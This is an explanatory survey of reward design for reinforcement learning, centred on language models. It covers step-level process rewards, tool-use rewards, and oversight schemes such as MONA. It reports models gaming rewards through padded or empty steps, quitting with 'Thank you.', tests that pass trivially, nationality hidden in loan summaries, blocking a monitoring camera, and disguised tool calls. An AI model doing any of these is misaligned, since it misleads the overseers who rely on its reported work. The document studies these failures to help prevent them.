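A broader comparison covered ten simulated tasks and eight real ones. "Attempts" is the number of practice runs a method needed to reach 80% of its final success rate.

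| Method | Simulated: success | Attempts | Real: success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Reward only for completion | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Progress as a potential | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

In simulation, the progress reward mainly sped up learning, and final success was almost the same. The gain on real robots was much larger, but the two methods also used different learning algorithms there, so the reward may not explain all of it.

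The potential protects the reward for completion, but that reward still depends on the same vision model, because the program gives the reward of 1 as soon as the model's estimate of progress reaches 0.95. In a separate test on 180 recorded attempts, the model classified the outcome correctly 92.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5. If a robot finds a position that the model wrongly classifies as success, it still earns the full reward. Tan and colleagues therefore offer an optional check that compares the estimate measured from the start with the one measured from the goal. When the two disagree strongly, as they tend to in unfamiliar situations, the program stays close to its previous estimate.

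## Rewarding each reasoning step of a language model

A language model that receives a reward for each reasoning step controls how many rewards it collects, because its output determines the number of steps.

### A written solution as a series of states

Language models write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fits the standard model of reinforcement learning. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is that text with the new token added, so the current state and action fully determine it. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Because every episode is finite, designers commonly set γ to 1.

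A designer can reward the finished answer or each reasoning step, which might be a line of algebra or a short paragraph. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write the return for a K-step solution as the sum of its step rewards, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K.

These rewards usually come from a *process reward model*, a second neural network that reads the question and the solution so far and scores the latest step, often between 0 and 1. It learns from solutions with each step labelled "correct" or "incorrect". Human labels are expensive. The best-known collection, PRM800K, contains 800,000 of them but covers only 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*). A cheaper method, used by Prakash and Buvanesh, is to complete the solution several times from each step and label the step correct if any completion succeeds. But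 this only tests whether success is still possible, so a step that adds nothing can count as correct.

If every step gets a positive score and the scores are added up, each extra step raises the return whether or not it helps. The model can't revisit an earlier state, because its text only grows, but it can keep collecting reward by writing one trivial step after another, much as the boat in CoastRunners did by going back to the same states.

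### Padding a solution with trivial steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, where they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The reward was the sum of each step's score from a process reward model, plus 5 if the answer was correct. During training, solutions became longer and the number of steps rose sharply. Many steps were short and meaningless, and eventually the model wrote steps of a single word or an emoji.

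In one sample, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The solution began with plausible steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later, it included steps that consisted of "ready" or "nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42, and no step can score more than 1, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

Gao and colleagues found that the process reward model could give high scores to meaningless or unnecessary steps. Low scores also add to the return, so 34 steps scored at 0.15 each earn more than a correct answer.

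The model solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a standard test, before training and 11.2% after one pass through the training data. When trained on correct answers alone, it solved 30.6%.

Gao and colleagues also tested two simple remedies by padding a correct solution to a word problem about baseball cards. The first subtracts a constant penalty for each step. Adding nonsense such as "Step done." or copies of a middle step still raised the return. A larger penalty would prevent this, but it would have to exceed 0.98 to stop a repeated step that scores 0.98 from adding to the return, and every useful step would lose reward as well. The second remedy divides the total score by the number of steps. It failed when the solution repeated its last sentence enough times, because repeating a high-scoring sentence raises the average.

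### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two other changes to the scores. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0).

Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps lose reward. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step earns only the reward for the answer. If s₁, s₂, … are the scores, the rewards add up to

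(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_K₋₂ − s_K₋₁) + s_K₋₁ = s₁.

Every score except the first cancels, so the total does not depend on the number of steps.

The table applies these rules to the first five scores in the padded sample (0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93), treated as a complete solution. It uses η = 0.9 for Clip and leaves out the reward for the answer.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Clip | Delta |
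|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 4.78 | 0.956 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Plus three trivial steps (0.20, 0.12, 0.13) | 5.23 | 0.654 | −2.25 | 0.98 |
| Plus three repeated steps (0.98 each) | 7.72 | 0.965 | 0 | 0.98 |

Under Clip, trivial steps with low scores lose reward, and repeated steps that score well have no effect on it. But because steps can only lose reward, a model may do better to give up on a hard problem. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a correct answer, which is worth 5, and an attempt takes three steps that each score 0.2 below the threshold. The expected reward is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for trying and about 0 for stopping at once.

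#### How Delta differs from potential-based shaping

Delta's rewards cancel in much the same way as those from potential-based shaping. With γ = 1 and the score as the potential, shaping would give each step its own score minus the score of the previous step. The potential is usually set to zero at the end, so the shaping rewards would add up to −s₀, where s₀ is the score of the question alone, which the model can't change.

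Delta subtracts in the other direction, which leaves s₁, the score of the first step. The model writes that step, so Delta can change which solution is best. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the effect is limited because s₁ is at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5. A higher-scoring first step can therefore make up for a chance of success at most 20 percentage points lower.

Training credits each step with the rewards from that point on. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for the answer, so a trivial step gets no credit for later trivial steps. But the last step gets no score, so writing one more step before finishing still brings slightly more credit than finishing now. Clipping the scores first removes this advantage, because no score is then above zero.

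The results on MATH fit this analysis, though the differences between the last three rows are small.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers + summed scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers + Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers + Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Gao and colleagues then trained six models with both Clip and Delta. These changes prevented the damage from padding, but the step scores added little. On MATH, the models' accuracy was on average about 0.4 percentage points higher than with rewards for correct answers alone, and one of the six did slightly worse.

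### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Process reward models are more successful at choosing among finished solutions. A program generates many solutions, scores every step and typically picks the solution whose worst step has the highest score. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a close approximation of this rule to choose from 1,024 attempts at each MATH problem, which raised accuracy from 42.4% for a single attempt to 62.6%. They argue that training should use the same rule instead of adding the scores.

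In their method, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. They illustrate the difference with a solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with several mistakes. Their process reward model can give negative scores. The last column below applies the exact rule, while the program uses a smoothed version.

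| Step | Score | Credit when scores are summed | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With summed scores, the whole faulty solution earns 2.54. The three planning steps alone earn 2.71, so the model would get more reward by stopping before it tries to solve anything. It would get even more by continuing to plan, at almost 1 per step. Training on this example makes planning steps more likely and solving steps less likely, including step 4, even though it scored 0.90.

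Cheng and colleagues trained models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With worst-step credit and no checked answers, training remained stable until about step 270. After that, the reward from the process reward model kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply.

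Scoring a solution by its worst step removes the reward for padding, because adding a step can never raise the minimum score. But it also gives the model a reason to say as little as possible, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake that lowers the minimum. If every step independently has a 10% chance of a bad score, a ten-step solution avoids bad scores only 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a one-step reply.

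### Planning forever, one giant step and "Happy Birthday"

Cheng and colleagues observed three ways in which models exploited the step scores.

When step scores were summed, models learned to plan without solving. Asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but never put in any numbers. This is lingering, since the model collects reward for safe planning steps instead of finishing. It is also partly quitting, because the model stops before the steps likely to lose it reward.

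Models also learned to write a whole solution as a single step. The training program compares each solution's rewards with an average from other solutions to the same problem, and one version subtracted the average reward per step once for every step. If that average is 0.2, a three-step solution loses 0.6 and a one-step solution loses 0.2, even when both earned the same total. The program treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it worked through a triangle problem in a single block and got √545 instead of 30, and the process reward model could no longer score the steps separately. Unlike a model that lingers or quits, this one still attempts the whole task but avoids the per-step penalty by merging its steps. Subtracting an average per token instead removed the incentive.

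In the failure at about training step 270, the language model quit, replying with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model scores each reasoning step using only the text up to that point. A polite opening contains no error, so it gets a high score, and by stopping there the language model avoids later steps that could score lower. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

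To remedy this, they added checked answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems. A reply of "Thank you." earns nothing on those problems. Training then stayed about as stable as it did with checked answers for every problem.

### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman and colleagues found similar behavior with a process reward model that writes out its reasons before judging each step. To train it without human labels or known answers, they had another language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then tried several ways of turning the judgments into rewards.

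One reward formula gives 60% of the weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. A model trained with it learned to split simple operations into many small steps. A solution with four correct steps, one wrong step and a wrong answer earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 for its steps. Splitting the four correct steps into 20 raises this to 0.4 × 20/21 = 0.38, although the mistake is still there.

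Even a gain of 0.06 can matter, because the training method compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all 16 fail, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps. Dividing by a small spread then turns a small difference into a strong training signal. This formula gave the worst results of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

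Another formula led the models to do the opposite and merge their solutions into a single step. In a solution of K steps, each correct step earns 1/K and each wrong step loses 1/K. The program compares these rewards with the average over all steps in all 16 solutions. A correct step in a five-step solution earns 0.2, but a correct solution written as one step earns 1, far above the average. A fully correct solution earns a total of 1 in both cases, so the incentive to merge steps comes from comparing individual steps.

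Models could also get a high score for the whole solution without solving the problem correctly. Some ended their answers with an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The process reward model judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real tests fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to replies with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

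The most successful method used the step judgments only to choose which steps the verdict applied to. It strengthened correct steps in solutions with an above-average verdict and weakened wrong steps in solutions with a below-average one. Its accuracy averaged 44.0% on three tests, compared with 41.1% for using the verdict alone and 38% for training on checked answers. Without a penalty on steps, even this method led to splitting. In very long solutions, the process reward model missed many mistakes, so the training had few wrong steps to weaken.

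Rahman and colleagues' main result, 47.4% on six tests compared with 43.9% for checked answers, uses only the process reward model's verdict on whole solutions. It shows that such a model can judge whole solutions well, but it isn't evidence for rewarding each step.

### Rewards for using tools

A language model that works as an agent can call tools, for example to search the web or query a database. Rewarding these calls can encourage ones that serve no purpose. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this *tool-call hacking* in *Proof-of-Use*. The agent makes properly formatted calls and gives correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

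The usual reward for such agents is a weighted sum of a score for correct formatting and a score for the final answer. If a model already knows the answer, it can run a search, ignore the results and still earn full reward. It may then also ignore search results when its memory is wrong. The problem is worse for searches than for running code, because a program's output often goes directly into the answer, while a search result affects the answer only if the model uses it.

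Ma and colleagues describe two signs of tool-call hacking. Agents come to rely on a narrow set of tools, and meaningful changes to the search results don't change their reasoning or answers. DeepResearcher, an earlier agent, used a shrinking variety of tools during training. An agent could also narrow its choices because one tool is the best, so changing the search results is the more direct test.

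Their remedy gives every search result an identification number. After each call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it will use. A properly formatted and consistent statement earns +1, and anything else earns −1. The program averages these rewards over the steps, so extra searches don't add up to a larger total.

The citation reward alone would still favour a pointless search over none, because an agent can earn +1 by calling every result unhelpful and citing nothing, while an agent that answers without searching earns 0. Ma and colleagues therefore add a reward based on whether the evidence matters. The program makes the cited evidence worse and measures how much this lowers the agent's estimated probability that the evidence is helpful. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6, and no change earns nothing. Another reward depends on whether the final answer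 agrees with the cited evidence. As training goes on, the weight shifts from the step rewards to the correctness of the answer.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar behavior in a widely used product. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as a form of reward hacking. It was the most frequent misaligned behavior that the company tracked in that model. A reward for making a search, regardless of its purpose, would encourage this behavior.

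The company found that it could have caught the problem before release by replaying earlier conversations with the new model. But the method predicts less reliably how often the behavior will occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that the later GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, or about one reply in 2,800. The error seems to come mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

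### The case for step rewards

Step rewards can teach a model to solve a problem that it almost never solves by chance. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, show this with one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 for which

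12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both are zero at (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A model can get some steps right, such as finding the factors, and still give a wrong answer.

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this problem with two different rewards. The model initially solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. For the other reward, a language model acted as judge and gave credit for each of five intermediate results, with exponentially larger rewards for later results. This raised the success rate to 92.2%. Some successful solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution.

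The design avoids several of the problems above. The model has only five results to find, so trivial steps earn nothing, and the increasing rewards give it a reason to continue. Sowerby and colleagues found the same advantage for subgoal rewards that increase towards a goal. However, Clay and colleagues built the reward by hand for a single problem whose solution they knew, and tested the model on that same problem. The experiment shows what accurate step rewards can do, but it doesn't show that a process reward model can supply them for thousands of unfamiliar problems.

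Another of their experiments shows a disadvantage of partial credit. They trained models to produce a film quotation. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, initially produced it about 0.5% of the time. This rose to 10% when only the exact quotation earned a reward, and to nearly 50% when the reward depended on how close the text was to the quotation. But when they first taught the model the quotation, raising its starting rate to 14%, the exact-match reward worked better and brought the rate to 98.7%. The reward for closeness probably gave too little incentive to correct the last few errors.

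Cheng and colleagues tested worst-step credit in ordinary training on many problems. Models trained with it needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one test as models trained with checked answers alone. The table gives average accuracy on five tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Checked answers only | Step scores only | Step scores + 10% checked answers |
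|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination did best for all three models. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of its advantage over checked answers comes from one small test, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On the other four tests, its average advantage is only about 0.6 percentage points for this model, compared with about 3.5 points for the other two.

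These figures come from the best version of each model saved during training. This matters most for the runs that used only step scores, because they eventually collapsed. Someone who trains a model this way has to stop before it collapses, and needs at least some checked answers to know when.

### The case for rewarding only the answer

Rewarding only the final answer gives the model no extra reward for padding its solution or for merging and splitting steps. It also avoids the need for a process reward model, which can be expensive to train and easy to exploit. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. The small gains from Clip and Delta suggest that step scores may add little when the model already solves enough problems to learn from correct answers.

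Checking the final answer does not show how the model reached it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards based on this check can encourage guessing, invented reasoning and misuse of tools, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a valid derivation.

One of Cheng and colleagues' runs also collapsed despite using checked answers, which it combined with step scores at double the usual weight. At training step 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check. The checker rewarded them in full, and the process reward model did not penalize them because its training data contained no such repetition. Accuracy dropped sharply within five updates. Cheng and colleagues then tried counting repetitive solutions as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector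 missed.

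## Choosing rewards: outcomes only, guidance on the way, or both

The choice between rewarding a language model for its answer and rewarding it for every step is a recent case of an older disagreement. Russell and Norvig advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not the behaviour they expect to achieve it. Knox and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto give the same advice in almost the same words. But in 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto argued that a limited agent can serve its designer better with a reward that differs from the designer's aim.

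### What each argument assumes

Let J(π) be the score the designer would give to a policy π. If an agent always finds the policy with the highest expected return, the designer should use J as the reward, because the agent will then find the policy with the highest J, and no other reward can lead to a better one.

Let π(r) be the policy an agent actually reaches with reward r. The designer wants the r that maximizes J(π(r)), and this r can differ from J because real agents have limited training time and foresight. Sorg, Singh and Lewis later studied how to compute such rewards.

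Both arguments assume that the designer can write J down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes instead that the true reward is too complex to write exactly. In that case, even a reward for outcomes alone only approximates the aim.

### Paying a hungry agent to drink

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested their argument in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The aim is to keep the agent's hunger satisfied for as many steps as possible. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. An outcome reward would pay 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. The best reward they found was different:

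| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses less reward once it has drunk, so this reward encourages drinking as a subgoal.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, compared 5,196 rewards in a version with 200-step episodes. They trained Q-learning agents on each reward and counted the steps without hunger during training. With γ = 0.99, the best reward was 0.5 for every step without hunger and −0.05 for every step with it, regardless of thirst, so drinking earned nothing extra. This reward is the outcome reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Since every episode has the same length, both rewards have the same best policy.

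They also compared 107 rewards written by people. The plain outcome reward was the best for two learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, but not for Q-learning or DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The best reward therefore depends on the learner, as Singh, Lewis and Barto argued, but it need not include a bonus for the subgoal.

Rewarding only outcomes works well when the agent succeeds often enough to learn from it, as in the LavaGap task. Guidance is more useful when success is very rare, as in the DoorKey task. But a reward chosen for a weak agent may suit a stronger one poorly, so the designer has to test it again as the agent improves.

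An agent rewarded only at the goal has no reason to linger, and if it isn't penalised for each step, it has no reason to destroy itself to avoid further penalties. It may still take risks, because discounting makes the reward worth more the sooner the agent reaches the goal, and if crashing carries no penalty, a crash loses the agent only that reward.

Designers can combine outcome rewards with guidance through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) looks for other rewards that preserve the best policy, speed up learning and are easy to interpret. A teacher who knows the best policy designs the reward once in one method, and adapts it to the agent's current behavior in another. Both methods require someone who can already solve the task, so Devidze also proposes one in which the agent designs its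 own guidance during training.

### Eight checks on a delivery robot

The driving audit's comparison of crashing, parking and arriving comes from eight checks that Knox and colleagues intend for reward functions in general. An invented example shows how the checks work. A delivery robot needs 100 steps to carry a parcel to a door, and each run lasts at most 500 steps. The designer gives it +0.1 for every step in which it moves, +10 for a delivery and −4 for a crash, which ends the run. The table gives undiscounted returns for this reward and three attempts to fix it.

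| Reward | Deliver | Circle until time runs out | Stay parked | Crash halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| No step bonus | 10 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| No step bonus, crash penalty of 9,990 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −9,990 |
| Step cost of 0.01, crash penalty of 4 | 9 | −5 | −5 | −4.5 |

The designer can go through the checks as questions:

1. *Does the reward pay for behaviour instead of outcomes?* The step bonus does. The designer should remove it or replace it with guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged.
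2. *Does the reward rank runs as people would?* The original reward ranks circling above delivering and crashing above staying parked.
3. *How much risk does it accept?* Without the bonus, the ranking is right, but the indifference point is 4/14, or about 0.29. The robot gains by setting out unless it crashes on more than 71% of trips. If people accept one crash in 1,000 trips, the penalty has to be 9,990.
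4. *Does the trained agent misbehave in a way that earns reward?* The designer can compare an observed run with the same run minus the bad behaviour. If the robot makes a needless lap of 20 steps before delivering, it earns 22 instead of 20.
5. *Does the reward leave out anything important?* It ignores damage to the parcel, so the robot has no reason to carry it gently.
6. *Does it count anything twice?* If the designer added a penalty for repair costs, the robot would pay for the same crash damage twice.
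7. *Did the designer adjust the reward until the agent behaved well?* The reward may then work only with that learning algorithm.
8. *Is the description complete?* It should include the discount factor, the length of a step and everything that ends a run. With γ = 0.99, the original reward makes delivering worth 10.04 and circling 9.93. With γ = 0.999, delivering is worth 18.6 and circling 39.4.

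Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault, while failing the others is only a warning.

The last row of the table shows why the designer should repeat the checks after every repair. A step cost stops the circling, but a parked robot now loses 5 by the time limit, so crashing halfway earns a higher total than staying parked, and crashing at once earns a higher total still. The step cost also raises the crash penalty needed for a tolerance of one crash in 1,000 trips, from 9,990 to about 13,990, because staying parked now loses reward.

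The checks can reveal lingering, risk-taking and self-destruction, but the designer still has to fix these problems. The checks also cover only the runs the designer thinks to compare. A designer who had never imagined the boat's lagoon would not have calculated the return for circling in it.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Most designers find their rewards by trying one, watching the agent learn and adjusting the numbers. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. To test how well this works, the researchers gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour with the hungry and thirsty agent. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The designers of the ten best agents would each get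 a $10 bonus.

All the available algorithms could learn the task from the outcome reward, but 97% of participants added guidance. For 53%, the final reward misstated the task, meaning that in at least one layout of food and water, the best policy for that reward did worse than the best policy for the outcome reward.

The usual cause was that participants rated how good each situation was without considering how the ratings would add up. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy is then to stay at the water and drink forever. When the food is nine steps away, the agent earns 0.3 for each of nine steps on the way there. It eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, then loses 1 for each of nine steps on the way back. The total is

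2.7 + 9 − 0.35 − 9 = 2.35

for 28 steps, or less than 0.1 per step, even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food. Staying at the water earns 0.3 per step.

Another participant explained this problem aloud, warning against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. That participant's reward function still gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

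Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, in which a reward suits one algorithm but works poorly with others. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, as each had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with DDQN, while their final choice scored about 1,000.

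This definition is broad. Participants tried about four rewards each, so even a sensible choice could easily lose to one of the others on one of three algorithms. The experiment with 5,196 rewards gives stronger evidence. When Booth and colleagues changed only the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking of the rewards was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship).

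### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward may be right for the situations its designer had in mind and wrong elsewhere. In Booth and colleagues' study, 25 of the 30 final rewards were valid in the easy layouts, but only 14 were valid in all layouts. To address this problem, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the designer's aim, not as the aim itself.

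Their method considers many possible true rewards. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If the true reward is r*, the probability that the designer writes the reward r is proportional to

exp(β × the expected true return of the behaviour that r produces in training).

A larger β means a more reliable designer. The agent uses this rule in reverse to calculate how likely each possible true reward is.

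Suppose the designer tests a robot on dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. A true reward of −10, 0 or +10 for a lava square would lead to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about which is right. The robot therefore plans for the worst of the likely rewards. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and crossing one square of lava saves four steps, a robot that treats the missing lava penalty as zero gains 0.4 by crossing, but one that allows for −10 goes round because the possible loss is larger than the gain.

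Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps that were 5% lava, after training on maps with none. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method helped even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All robots did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

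Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Its choices also depend on what counts as zero reward. If the robot measures every option against its starting state, staying there is worth zero under every possible reward function. It may then stay put whenever one likely reward function makes moving worth less than zero. In the tests, measuring options against typical behaviour in training worked best.

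Inverse reward design can prevent risk-taking when the danger is new and the designer forgot to penalise it. It may also keep a robot from destroying itself in an unfamiliar hazard. But it doesn't correct lingering, risk-taking or self-destruction that the reward already encourages in the training environment, because it assumes that behaviour there is roughly what the designer wanted. If circling earns the delivery robot the most reward in the test building, the method treats that as evidence that the designer wanted it to circle. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps this assumption.

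### Letting an overseer do the looking ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent on each step separately, as if γ were 0. At each step, the agent receives any immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a prediction of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The first steps of a plan that brings reward only later therefore get no credit unless the overseer can see why they are useful.

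The overseer's approval resembles a potential, except that mistakes in it can change the final policy. In potential-based shaping, a wrong potential cancels out of the return, but a MONA agent considers only one step, so nothing cancels. The agent learns the best policy if the approvals equal the true values of the next states, and it does at least as well as an expert if they equal the values under that expert's policy.

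Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards to train Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model.

- **Writing code.** The model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program. It earned reward for correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write the same trivial test ten times. When it had to sort a list, it tested a list that was already sorted and returned its input unchanged. This earned more reward than the MONA model's work but did worse on hidden tests.
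- **Judging loans.** The model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the summary's tone. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality. It scored about 0.4 out of 1, the most possible from cash flow alone.
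- **Camera Dropbox.** In a small grid, an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. The step costs total at most 0.5, so they can't outweigh the second box.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's published data, that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of Camera Dropbox runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs. The approval came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, so the MONA result is for an ideal overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, and it cheated again when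 it looked too far ahead.

Cheating also returned when the approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The model being trained again learned to slip nationality into the summary.

#### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can't easily learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have made the move difficult or impossible to learn, and for this reason they did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers.

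Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple models that learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this result doesn't show that a learned overseer prevents cheating.

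#### Effects on lingering, risk and self-destruction

MONA removes the incentive to linger to collect later bonuses. With the delivery robot's original reward, circling and heading for the door both earn an immediate 0.1, so slightly higher approval for heading to the door is enough to make the robot prefer it. An overseer who approves of anything that looks busy could still teach the robot to circle.

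The time saved by a shortcut no longer counts either, unless the overseer considers it. Whether the robot takes the risk then depends on the immediate reward and how well the overseer judges the danger.

The agent no longer has a reason to destroy itself to escape future step penalties, but the penalty for the current step still counts. If a step carries a penalty of 0.01 and a harmful exit carries none, the agent earns 0 for leaving and −0.01 for continuing. It will then prefer to continue only if the overseer's approval for continuing exceeds the approval for leaving by more than 0.01.
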